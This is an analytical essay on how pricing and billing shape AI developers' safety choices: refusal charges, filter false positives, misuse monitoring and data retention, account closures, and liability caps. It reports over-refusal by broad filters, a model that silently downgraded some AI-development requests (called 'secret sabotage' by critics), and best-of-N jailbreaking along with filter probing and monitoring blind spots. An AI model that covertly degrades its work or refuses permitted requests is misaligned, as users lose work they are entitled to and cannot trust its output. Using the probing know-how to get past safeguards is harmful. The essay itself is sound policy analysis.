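Customers have their own strong reasons to want fewer checkpoints. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so they could face many approval requests. Kai, an engineer interviewed in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, runs three or four sessions in parallel and said, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time". He still reviews work that affects other teams himself. This helps protect people his agent's mistakes could harm, but they are colleagues he will have to face, unlike a stranger whose bank details an agent leaks.

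Anthropic says that customers on Team and Enterprise plans who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. Some of that difference may be because more productive engineers adopted it first. If auto mode caused even part of the increase, its value to an employer is far greater than a few cents of token profit per task. In the shop example, the checkpoint costs the customer $3 in time and lost orders and changes the seller's income by less than 11 cents under every payment form. Pleasing customers therefore gives a developer a stronger commercial motive to remove checkpoints than selling a few more tokens does, however the developer charges.

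## Refusals: who pays when a request is declined

When a safety filter stops a harmless request, the customer gets no answer, and either the customer or the developer pays for the computing already done. Anthropic has twice changed its rules on who pays since 2025. A developer that doesn't charge for refusals bears part of the cost of its false positives, which gives it a reason to reduce them. But free refusals make it cheaper for attackers to search a filter for weaknesses.

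### Model refusals and filter blocks

Either the model or a filter attached to it can decline a request, such as the earlier question about mixing household cleaners. If the model declines, it writes a short reply saying it can't help, and a customer on per-token pricing pays for that reply like any other text. If a filter blocks the question, the answer stops partway or never starts. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, a filter block comes with a code that the customer's software can recognise, while a model's refusal is ordinary text.

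Every filter misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones, and a stricter setting reduces the first error but increases the second. Suppose 100 requests in every million are harmful. A lenient setting catches 90 of them and also blocks 10,000 harmless requests. A strict setting catches 99 but blocks 50,000 harmless ones. The strict setting therefore stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 40,000 more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare in this example, fewer than 1% of blocks are justified under either setting.

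Anthropic blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also helps against attempts to trick the filter, because a trick that gets only slightly past it usually reaches only harmless requests.

### Three billing rules in two years

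In 2025, Anthropic charged for whatever the model had written before the filter interrupted it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it stopped charging for requests that were blocked before the model wrote anything. According to the June version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, these requests also didn't count towards rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time. If the filter interrupted an answer partway through, the customer still paid for the input and the partial output.

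By September, Anthropic had started charging again for some requests blocked before any output. The current version of *Refusals and fallback* lists three charged categories: biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract a model's reasoning. Blocks for cybersecurity and general harms remain free. Anthropic says it charges to "disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale", and that it chose categories with few false positives. Blocked requests in every category now count towards rate limits.

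The table applies each rule to Fable 5.2's current price of $8 per million input tokens, with 2,000 tokens in each request. The honest customer sends 10,000 requests a month, and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them. The repeat offender makes 100,000 attempts to get past the filter, which blocks them all before any output is generated.

| Rule | Honest customer (100 blocks) | Repeat offender (100,000 blocks) |
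|---|---|---|
| 2025, assuming the usual charge for input | $1.60 | $1,600 |
| June 2026 | $0 | $0 |
| Since September 2026, biology | $1.60 | $1,600 |
| Since September 2026, cybersecurity | $0 | $0 |

If answers average 500 tokens, the honest customer's total monthly bill is about $360, so the charge adds less than half a percent. The customer probably cares much more about the 100 missing answers.

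A $1,600 charge might stop a student but not a government weapons programme. Smaller attacks would cost very little. At launch, Anthropic tested Fable 5 with an automated attacker that had 400 turns to get a harmful result, and 400 blocked requests of this size would cost $6.40. The rate limits may be a stronger deterrent than the charge, because blocked attempts were free and uncapped under the June rule, although Anthropic could still close the account.

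Someone who probes the cybersecurity filter still pays nothing for early blocks, even though hackers have an obvious reason to probe it. Anthropic tells users to expect Fable to pass many routine security tasks to a weaker model, so a charge for those blocks would fall heavily on honest security staff.

Honest biologists get less protection because Anthropic decides what counts as a false positive. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a block on material outside the filter's intended scope. That scope deliberately includes "dual-use" work (work that could help or harm people), such as toxicology and the design of new molecules. A chemist designing a heart drug would therefore pay for blocks that Anthropic presumably regards as correct.

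Customers can also pay for blocks they did not cause. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results. If an agent researching pesticides opens a web page that sets off the biology filter, the customer pays for the block.

### Retrying on another model

When Fable declines a request, Claude's apps usually pass it to a weaker Claude model, unless the user turns this off. API customers who haven't set up this fallback get no answer. Attempts to extract Fable's reasoning have no fallback.

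Switching models late in a long conversation can be expensive. Developers store a processed copy of the earlier conversation, called a cache, so the model doesn't have to reprocess it every turn. Each model needs its own cache, and creating one costs much more than reading one. If a 100,000-token conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5, creating the new cache would cost 62.5 cents at Opus 5's rate, while reading an existing one would cost 5 cents.

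Anthropic refunds the difference. Anthropic staff members Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that customers pay for the switch as if the cheaper model had already stored the conversation. Customers who program their own retries must claim the credit within five minutes (Anthropic, *Fallback credit*). In this example the credit is worth 57.5 cents, while the charge for the blocked request would be only 2 cents because Fable had already stored the conversation. For long conversations, the refund therefore matters far more to an honest customer than whether the block is free.

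When automatic retries are set up, Anthropic also sends later turns of the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour, so the customer doesn't pay for the same refusal at every turn.

### What a false positive costs the developer

Charging for blocked requests also changes what the developer loses when its filter makes a mistake. Suppose, for the same 2,000-token request with a 500-token answer, that computing costs half the list price and the model reads the whole request before the filter blocks it.

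| What happens to a harmless request | Customer pays | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 answers | 3.6 cents | 1.8 cents |
| Free block, no retry | Nothing | −0.8 cents |
| Free block, then Opus 5 answers | 2.3 cents | 0.3 cents |
| Charged block, no retry | 1.6 cents | 0.8 cents |
| Charged block, then Opus 5 answers | 3.9 cents | 1.9 cents |

When the developer doesn't charge for blocked requests, each false positive costs it between 1.5 and 2.6 cents of profit, so the profit recovered by a more accurate filter covers part of the cost of developing it. When the developer charges for the block and the customer retries, the developer earns slightly more than if the filter had made no mistake. The customer pays more and gets an answer from a weaker model.

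Anthropic limits this problem by charging for refusals only where it finds few false positives, and says it may change where it charges as it measures more. But outsiders can't check those measurements. The charges are small, and a developer would lose far more if annoyed customers left.

### Other developers' rules

xAI, which develops the Grok models, charges more for some blocked requests than for answers. If its system catches a violation of its usage guidelines before the model starts writing, customers of its Responses API pay a fee of 5 cents. At Grok 4.7's standard prices, the request in the example would cost 0.7 cents with a full answer, so a block earns xAI about seven times as much revenue. The repeat offender would pay $5,000, which is a stronger deterrent than Anthropic's charge. The honest customer would pay $5 for 100 mistakes, and xAI would have less direct financial reason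 to fix them.

Google's charges may depend on whether a filter or the model refuses the request. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro charges tokens for safety-rejected requests*, a user of Google's developer forum reports that Gemini 3 Pro blocked unsafe requests without using any tokens. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the user says, Google adds a hidden safety instruction, and the model reasons about the request and writes a refusal. The customer pays for the instruction, the reasoning and the refusal.

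This is one user's account, but it fits Google's general billing rule. A copy of the Gemini billing FAQ hosted by Apidog says customers don't pay for requests that fail with certain error codes. A refusal written by the model is a successful reply, so that exemption wouldn't cover it. Letting the model refuse may help customers, since it can explain its decision or answer the safe part of a question, but it also makes refusals a source of revenue.

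Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, now says that charges depend on whether billable processing occurred. Its wording earlier in 2026 focused on error codes and gave a block by a content filter as an example of a failed request that customers pay for if processing took place.

### The dispute over Fable 5's filters

Fable 5's filters activated in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, according to Anthropic. The direct loss of revenue was probably small, since flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, which cost half as much per token. If the affected sessions used as many tokens as others, moving them entirely to Opus would have reduced revenue by less than 2.5%.

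Some customers differ greatly from the average. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so a nurse asking about lab results would have hit the filter constantly, while an accountant might never have seen it. The company said building a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The overly broad filter therefore benefited Anthropic commercially by letting it start selling the model sooner.

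*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Fable 5's 319-page safety document revealed that the model would silently downgrade some requests about advanced AI development. Some AI researchers objected to this hidden restriction. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a laboratory worried about AI improving itself should stop using its own best model for that work and let everyone else use it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage".

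Anthropic apologised within days and made the intervention visible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it explained that a visible filter has to be robust because people can probe it, and that this takes time. A hidden filter could be narrower and cause very few false positives. But customers who don't know about a downgrade can't ask another model instead, or check whether they are paying the stronger model's price for the weaker model's work. The charge that Anthropic introduced by September also discourages probing, while keeping the customer informed.

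This restriction protects Anthropic's business as well as the public. The company's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models, and Anthropic also argued that foreign adversaries could use its help to improve their chips. Anthropic has similarly mixed motives for its filter against extracting the model's reasoning. Copying Claude's abilities could give powerful AI to people who remove the safeguards, but it would also create cheaper rivals. Refusing such a request costs Anthropic a few cents in tokens and may protect much larger sales. The company therefore has a reason to be overcautious here however it charges customers, and not all these refusals should count as money given up for safety.

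Three days after the launch, the American government gave Anthropic a much stronger reason to refuse more requests when it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. It did so because Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic found in its own tests that much weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and also flags more harmless coding requests. Nearly three weeks without sales of its best model almost certainly cost Anthropic far more than the extra false positives did.

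### How often models refuse harmless requests

Anthropic's 5% figure measures how often the filters triggered, including justified blocks. A later update, in August, reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. At that rate, a clinic that had seen 200 a week would see about 30. Because the new filter still covers dual-use research, most of the blocks it removed were presumably false positives.

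Opus 5 also hands over cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, so the difference may be because the model needs less protection, not because its filter is more accurate.

Tests that use only harmful requests can't measure over-refusal. One of Anthropic's partners found that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests in its cybersecurity test, but a filter that blocked everything would get the same score.

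On independent benchmarks, a refusal can look like a lack of ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators of Fable 5 tried to measure the model alone, while others scored what a customer would get, including refusals and answers from Opus 4.8. The second method is more useful to a buyer, but a low score could mean either that the filter blocked questions or that the model got them wrong.

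Researchers can't tell from session counts or benchmark scores whether Fable 5 refuses more harmless requests than GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. To rank the developers, they would have to send the same harmless requests to every model and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

### Refusals under each form of payment

The form of payment determines how much a seller loses on each refusal, and so how much a strict filter costs. The next table applies this to the earlier example of a filter that can stop nine more harmful requests by blocking 40,000 more harmless ones. It uses the same costs as before and assumes that nobody retries and that, under the last two forms of payment, each request would have led to a result or a sale.

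| Payment form | Effect of one more refusal on the seller | Seller's cost per extra harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token pricing, free refusals | −2.6 cents | $116 |
| Per-token pricing, charged refusals | −1 cent | $44 |
| Subscription | +1 cent | Saves $44 |
| Outcome-based pricing, $0.99 per result | −98 cents | $4,356 |
| Revenue share, 5% of a $20 sale | −99 cents | $4,400 |

Sellers paid by outcome or by a share of sales have by far the strongest reason to loosen their filters. If the average harmful request would do $10,000 of damage to third parties, the strict setting would prevent $90,000 of harm, but the seller paid by outcome would lose $39,200 and receive none of that benefit. In practice, requests to return a sofa rarely trigger a biology filter, so this incentive would matter more if developers began charging by outcome for security or laboratory work.

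A subscription gives the seller the opposite incentive, because a refusal uses less computing than an answer. The strict setting would save the seller $400 in total, even if the harm it prevented were trivial. But a subscriber in the earlier example was worth $240, so two cancellations would cost the seller more than it saved.

Falling back to a weaker model reduces the pressure to loosen a filter under every form of pricing except the flat fee. A seller paid by outcome loses no fee if the weaker model finishes the job, and a seller paid by the token keeps part of the sale. A wide safety margin therefore loses these sellers less revenue, but it also makes false positives less urgent to fix.

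Sellers could also reduce false positives by checking who the customer is. Anthropic lets security teams and life scientists apply for adjusted safeguards. Vetting an applicant takes staff time, so under per-token pricing a seller gains most from vetting customers who buy a lot of tokens. A small laboratory with equally legitimate work may wait longer or face more refusals.

Little evidence suggests that Anthropic sets its filters according to how customers pay. It says it sets safeguards for each model and policy area according to what the model can do, and the same categories apply to Fable's subscribers and API customers. Comparing Fable's subscription and API versions, as described earlier, would be a fairly cheap way to check. If a filter blocked 1% of harmless requests under one form of payment and 2% under the other, about 2,300 requests under each would give an 80% chance of detecting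 the difference. At 3.6 cents a request, the API half would cost about $83.

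## Misuse monitoring: computing cost, customer privacy and lost accounts

A developer that looks for misuse spread over many requests, such as the romance scam, has to pay for extra computing, persuade customers to let it store their data, and give up the revenue from accounts it closes. Of these, data storage caused the most trouble in 2026. In June, Anthropic began keeping business customers' conversations with its best models, and by September it had started to retreat from this policy.

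### The computing cost

Anthropic's safety filters have become much cheaper to run. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an early version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic put the added cost of a later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), at about 1%. Much of the saving came from running a very cheap check on every exchange and sending only the suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. For the earlier example of a Fable 5.2 request that sells for 3.6 cents and costs 1.8 cents to answer, the added cost would fall from about 0.4 cents to 0.02 cents.

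Those figures are for filters that judge an exchange as it happens. Reviewing weeks of use can cost far more. Suppose a customer sends 100 of these requests a day and pays $3.60 for them. If Claude Haiku 4.5 read the day's 250,000 tokens once, it would cost 25 cents at list prices, or 7% of the customer's bill. If it reread the last 30 days every night to look for slow-moving patterns, it would cost $7.50, about twice what the customer pays. A developer can avoid most of this cost by storing short summaries, or by rereading only the accounts that a cheap check has flagged, though a careful scammer might never trigger that check.

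### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and, for approved partners, Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. It also began storing all prompts to these models and their responses for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) pointed out that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements companies had already negotiated, and that companies couldn't opt out. They could keep their old terms only by staying on older models. Consumer plans didn't change, because Anthropic already stored those conversations.

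Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites best-of-N jailbreaking as one reason for its retention rule. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. If each version has a 1% chance, 300 attempts succeed at least once about 95% of the time. A developer could catch much of this by counting each account's blocked requests, without storing any text. Espionage and extortion campaigns are harder to catch, because every request may look harmless on its own. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze of OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about what security tools can detect in another.

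Anthropic also said the data would help it reduce false positives, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. Fewer false positives would benefit both its business and its customers. But Anthropic said it would not train models on the data, and it expected the rule to hurt sales. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company called the rule a risk to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". By April 2, Anthropic had already finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards, according to the update log of its safety policy.

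### Customers' objections

Storage is a problem for a regulated firm even if nobody at the developer ever reads the data. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a bank that lets another company hold its data has to notify its customers and update contracts. Laws also limit who may see legal files or drug safety reports at some firms. Under the June rule, a small group of approved Anthropic staff could read conversations its software had flagged, and the system logged each time they did. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* adds that Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years.

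Microsoft, which sells Claude through its cloud, reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 within two days of the launch while its lawyers reviewed the data retention requirement (TechRepublic, *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*, 2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, declined to run its verified tests on the model, to avoid exposing its secret questions. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms were unable to adopt the models, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). The head of the cloud-storage company Box predicted that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue" (Constellation Research, *Box CEO Levie says model prices falling, excited about open weight options*).

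How much revenue Anthropic lost is unknown. The export controls took Fable 5 off the market from June 12 to July 1, so even a clear drop in early sales would be hard to attribute to the storage rule.

### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's redesign

OpenAI took the opposite position on August 19, promising in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that eligible business customers could keep zero data retention on its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests while the stored text stays on the customer's infrastructure. Customers can instead let OpenAI store the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls.

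Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. Anthropic must have started work on it before OpenAI's post, because it designed the system with more than 100 customers and Bloomberg reported the plan the day after the post. OpenAI's offer may still have affected the system's terms or how soon Anthropic announced it.

The system wasn't ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention in the meantime. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this exemption mainly to customers' own internal applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. The furniture shop's public chatbot would probably not qualify. Everyone else stayed under the 30-day rule, which Anthropic also applied to Fable 5.2 in November. The new system entered public beta later that month, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining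 your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### What each design can detect

The table compares the arrangements, assuming that customers of Anthropic's new system turn on all of its optional privacy features.

| Arrangement | Where the text is stored | Can software link requests over time? | Who learns about a suspicious pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero data retention | Nowhere | No | Nobody, unless a single request looks harmful |
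| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or a cloud platform | Yes | Anthropic, whose approved reviewers can read flagged text |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | Yes | The customer |
| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | Yes | The customer; OpenAI learns only the category and severity |

Alerting the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief steals an employee's password and uses the company's Claude account to write malware, the company wants to know and can easily check whether the employee was at work. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen credentials.

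Sending alerts to the customer works badly when the customer is responsible for the misuse. If a company's managers told staff to break into a rival's network, those managers might receive the alert about their own attack. Anthropic's real-time filters would still apply, but its reviewers wouldn't read the conversations. OpenAI would at least learn that its software had detected a severe cybersecurity risk, and could close the account. But it couldn't read the text to tell whether this was an attack or an authorised security test, so it would depend on the customer to explain.

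OpenAI's current data rules let it withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read what the software flags. But OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, which would warn a customer who is misusing the service.

Both designs may also struggle with an attacker who works through several companies. If a hacker used stolen accounts at three firms, each firm would store a third of the evidence. Anthropic says its system can link activity across accounts, but doesn't say whether those accounts can belong to different companies. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, at the time of the September announcement neither developer had published an independent audit of its design or explained exactly what its software would classify as an attack.

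It is also unclear how much misuse the 30-day rule caught. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. Every case involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, which the rule doesn't cover. The rule and the stricter filters may have deterred attackers, but Fable 5 was also on sale for only about nine weeks of that period and cost more than the other models, and the report would omit any attacks that Anthropic failed to detect.

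### Did customers weaken monitoring?

Customers with the temporary exemption could use Fable for almost three months before the beta without any software comparing their requests over time. They were probably among Anthropic's safer customers, since Anthropic chose who was eligible and excluded most products open to the public. But Anthropic had said in June that it needed stored data to catch the most sophisticated attacks, and an obvious way for those attackers to get access is to use passwords stolen from large companies.

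In the longer run, the objections seem to have led to a better design, at least for protecting customers. The new system still detects misuse across requests, and it removes the main reason regulated firms refused to use Fable. If these firms would otherwise have stayed on older models without such detection, the new system could increase the amount of use that is monitored.

Customers pay for part of the monitoring. Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers who store their own data pay their cloud provider. That should be cheap, because 30 days of text from the customer in the earlier example would be about 30 megabytes. Staff cost more, and a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. If one request in 10,000 raised an alert,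 and an analyst who costs $60 an hour spent ten minutes on each alert, the reviews would add $10 to every $360 of tokens, or about 3%.

This also gives the customer a reason to review alerts quickly and carelessly when the likely victim is someone else. A bank will probably examine an alert about its own stolen passwords carefully. It has less to gain from investigating an employee who may be using Claude to harass a neighbour, unless the bank could be held responsible.

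Bargaining power probably mattered more in this dispute than the form of payment. The companies that objected mostly buy tokens or business plans in large quantities, and Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses. Consumer subscribers never had zero data retention, and Anthropic offered them no exemption.

### Closing accounts

Monitoring also costs a developer the revenue from the accounts it closes. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in roughly $2 billion over nine months, but the company wouldn't necessarily lose that much by closing all their accounts. When computing power is scarce, a developer can sell the freed capacity to someone else. Some customers would also stop breaking the rules if warned.

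In September 2025 Anthropic gave up revenue without waiting for signs of misuse. It barred companies majority-owned by entities from countries such as China, including their subsidiaries abroad, from using its services, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). It argued that these companies could use its models to build applications for hostile militaries and intelligence services. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reports that Anthropic expected to lose revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

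If that meant $200–300 million a year, it equalled 4–7% of the company's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. Almost all the customers it barred must have been doing harmless work, such as writing code or answering shoppers' questions. A company that cared only about that year's income would have waited for evidence against individual accounts.

Anthropic had other reasons for the ban, though. It covered ByteDance and Alibaba, which develop competing models, and Anthropic's chief executive had publicly argued for technology sanctions on China. Growth also made the lost revenue easier to absorb. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in $200–300 million in less than two days, although its Chinese customers would probably have been spending more by then too.

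The effect on safety is uncertain because the barred companies had alternatives. Within hours, the Chinese developer Zhipu offered them a tool for switching to its own model, with 20 million free tokens. The ban made Claude less useful to China's military only to the extent that Zhipu's model was worse or the companies failed to get around the ban through resellers.

### Monitoring under each form of payment

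Whether an AI seller gains by finding an abusive account depends on how the account pays. Suppose a fake online shop never ships what it sells and uses an AI agent to reassure buyers who ask about their orders. In one month, the shop makes $100,000 in sales, and the agent handles 10,000 conversations, using tokens that sell for $1,000 and cost $500 to produce. In 6,000 of those conversations, the buyer stops replying after an answer, so the conversation counts as resolved under a rule like Intercom's.

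| Payment form | Seller's monthly revenue | Effect of closing the account on monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token pricing | $1,000 | −$500 |
| Subscription, $200 a month | $200 | +$300 |
| Outcome-based pricing, $0.99 per resolution | $5,940 | −$5,440 |
| Revenue share, 5% of sales | $5,000 | −$4,500 |

If checking an account costs $1 and one account in 1,000 belongs to a fake shop, the seller spends $1,000 to find each fake shop. The subscription seller recovers this if the shop would otherwise have operated for a little over three more months. The other sellers lose both the $1,000 and the shop's business, even though closing the account saves buyers $100,000 a month. They would need another reason to check, such as the threat of a lawsuit or bad publicity.

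A subscription seller has an incentive to find heavy users, who aren't necessarily dangerous. A student who runs coding agents all night costs the seller more than someone who asks ten questions about poisons, so a seller focused on cost would limit the student first. Usage quotas also reduce how much the seller saves by closing an abusive account, because they already cap what that account can cost.

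If someone steals a company's password under per-token pricing, the developer bills the company for the thief's tokens and earns more until somebody notices, unless it refunds the charge. The company may notice the theft from its bill, since a company that usually spends $3,000 a month will probably ask about an invoice for $40,000. Under a flat fee, the bill stays the same, so the company can't notice the theft that way.

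Sellers paid by outcome or by a share of sales can more easily notice the fraud. To verify 6,000 resolutions, the seller needs records of the conversations, and a sample would show that thousands of people were asking about missing orders. A seller owed 5% of sales needs to see the shop's accounts, where refunds and disputed card payments would stand out. These sellers also often negotiate with each customer, which makes it harder for a fake shop to sign up. But they have the most to lose by acting on what they find. They may also struggle to offer zero data retention, unless the customer keeps the records and lets them check.

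The 2026 dispute doesn't fit the table's simplest prediction, that developers paid by the token will avoid looking for abuse. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from metered use and imposed its strictest monitoring rule on customers who mostly pay that way. It softened the rule because legitimate customers objected, which could have happened under any of the four forms of payment.

### Open-weight models

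None of these monitoring systems works for a model that people run on their own computers. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They can't then close a user's account, withdraw the downloaded model or see what people ask it. If they want to limit misuse, they have to take most of their precautions before release.

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Removing material about cyberattacks from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement, and the new model was still much better at hacking than the previous one.

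The lost ability affects security staff as much as criminals. Anthropic can sell Fable to the public and Mythos to approved partners, but a developer that publishes weights has to choose one level of ability for everyone. Determined users could also train the missing skills back in.

The form of payment affects Moonshot's decision less than it affects monitoring. Moonshot earns nothing directly from people who run the model themselves, so it doesn't profit from their abuse or save money by preventing it. It may lose some reputation and some sales of its own hosted service if the model gets a lower test score. Other companies that host the model could monitor their customers, but a host that charges by the token has the same reason as any metered seller to keep a paying abuser, and customers who don't want to be monitored can download the weights.

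## Who pays when the AI causes harm

In their standard contracts, developers refuse to pay for many of the losses their models cause customers, and cap most of the rest at what the customer paid over the past year. These limits don't bind third parties, who can sue under negligence and product liability law. The form of payment sets the size of the cap and can also affect whether a court holds the developer responsible for what its customer did.

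### What the standard contracts cover

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, businesses get Claude "as is", with no promise that its answers are accurate. Customers must decide whether an answer suits their purpose and where a person should review it. Anthropic owes nothing for lost profits, data or goodwill, and limits its liability for other losses to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. These limits apply even if Anthropic was negligent, as far as the law allows. California law, which governs these contracts for customers outside Europe, doesn't let a company limit its liability for harm it causes wilfully.

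The main exception is intellectual property. If someone sues a paying customer, claiming that Claude's output copied their work, Anthropic pays for the defence and any damages the court awards, without a cap. Anthropic extended this promise, called an indemnity, to businesses in late 2023, following Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Developers choose their own training data, so the company best able to prevent this harm also pays for it.

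The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement has the same 12-month cap, except for gross negligence (extreme carelessness) or wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the same exceptions from the January 1, 2026 version. The 2025 version also requires customers to cover OpenAI's losses if a third party sues over an application they built on its models. If the furniture shop's assistant gave a neighbour's address to a stranger and the neighbour sued OpenAI, the shop would have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages. Anthropic requires its customers to cover fewer claims, namely those about data they supplied (which might include the neighbour's address) or about use that broke its rules.

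Developers have written similar terms for agents. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make users responsible for what their Dots do and buy, and for supervising them in proportion to the possible consequences. Google Cloud also caps its liability at 12 months' fees. In October, according to ConductAtlas, it began requiring customers to indemnify it for breaches involving AI agents as well.

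OpenAI won't honour its copyright indemnity if the customer switched off or ignored a relevant filter or safety feature, so customers have a financial reason to use them. A developer could apply the same kind of condition to other harms, for example by compensating a customer for an agent's mistakes only if the customer had kept the recommended checkpoints.

### How the form of payment sets the cap

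Suppose the shop's ordering agent handles 12,000 orders a year and makes a $500 mistake in 1% of them, for a total loss of $60,000. The table shows the most the shop could recover under a 12-month cap, even if it proved the developer was at fault.

| Payment form | Fees over 12 months, which set the cap | Share of the loss covered |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token pricing, 60 cents per order | $7,200 | 12% |
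| Subscription, $200 a month | $2,400 | 4% |
| Outcome-based pricing, $0.99 per completed order | About $11,800 | 20% |
| Revenue share, 5% of each $20 sale | $12,000 | 20% |

The cap also weakens the incentive to make gradual improvements. A fix that halved the number of mistakes would save the shop $30,000, but a developer paid by the token would still owe the full $7,200. That amount would fall only if the agent made fewer than 15 mistakes a year, down from 120.

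The size of the cap has little to do with how dangerous the product is. After one month, a new customer on per-token pricing would have paid $600 and could recover at most that amount. A 20% price cut, such as the one Anthropic made with Fable 5.2, would lower the yearly cap from $7,200 to $5,760 without reducing the shop's losses from mistakes. A developer paid only by royalty might have received nothing while a drug was in trials, so its cap would be zero when the first patients took it. A drug company would probably insist on a fixed minimum cap.

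These caps protect the developer less if one flaw harms many customers, because each customer has its own cap. In principle, the caps would add up to roughly a year's revenue, which for Anthropic is more than $33 billion. But Anthropic's customers must arbitrate disputes and can't join a class action, and few shops would hire a lawyer to recover at most $7,200.

### A refund is not compensation

The outcome contracts with published rules offer refunds when the service fails, but not compensation for the losses that the failure causes. Intercom, for example, may cancel its charge but doesn't promise to pay for a sofa that a shopper can no longer return. OpenAI's pay-on-completion contracts probably improve on its standard agreement, under which fees are generally non-refundable, but there is no sign that OpenAI also covers customers' losses.

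In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found the airline negligent, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

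If Air Canada had been paying 99 cents per resolution, the conversation might well have counted as a resolution, since Moffatt got a clear answer and went on to buy his tickets. Refunding the fee would have returned 99 cents of the airline's C$812 loss. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it applies the familiar principle that a company is responsible for what it tells its customers. It leaves open whether the airline could recover the money from whoever supplied the chatbot.

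### Claims by third parties

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects even if they were careful. The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But a court can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, and can ease the burden of proof when the technology makes a claim excessively difficult to prove.

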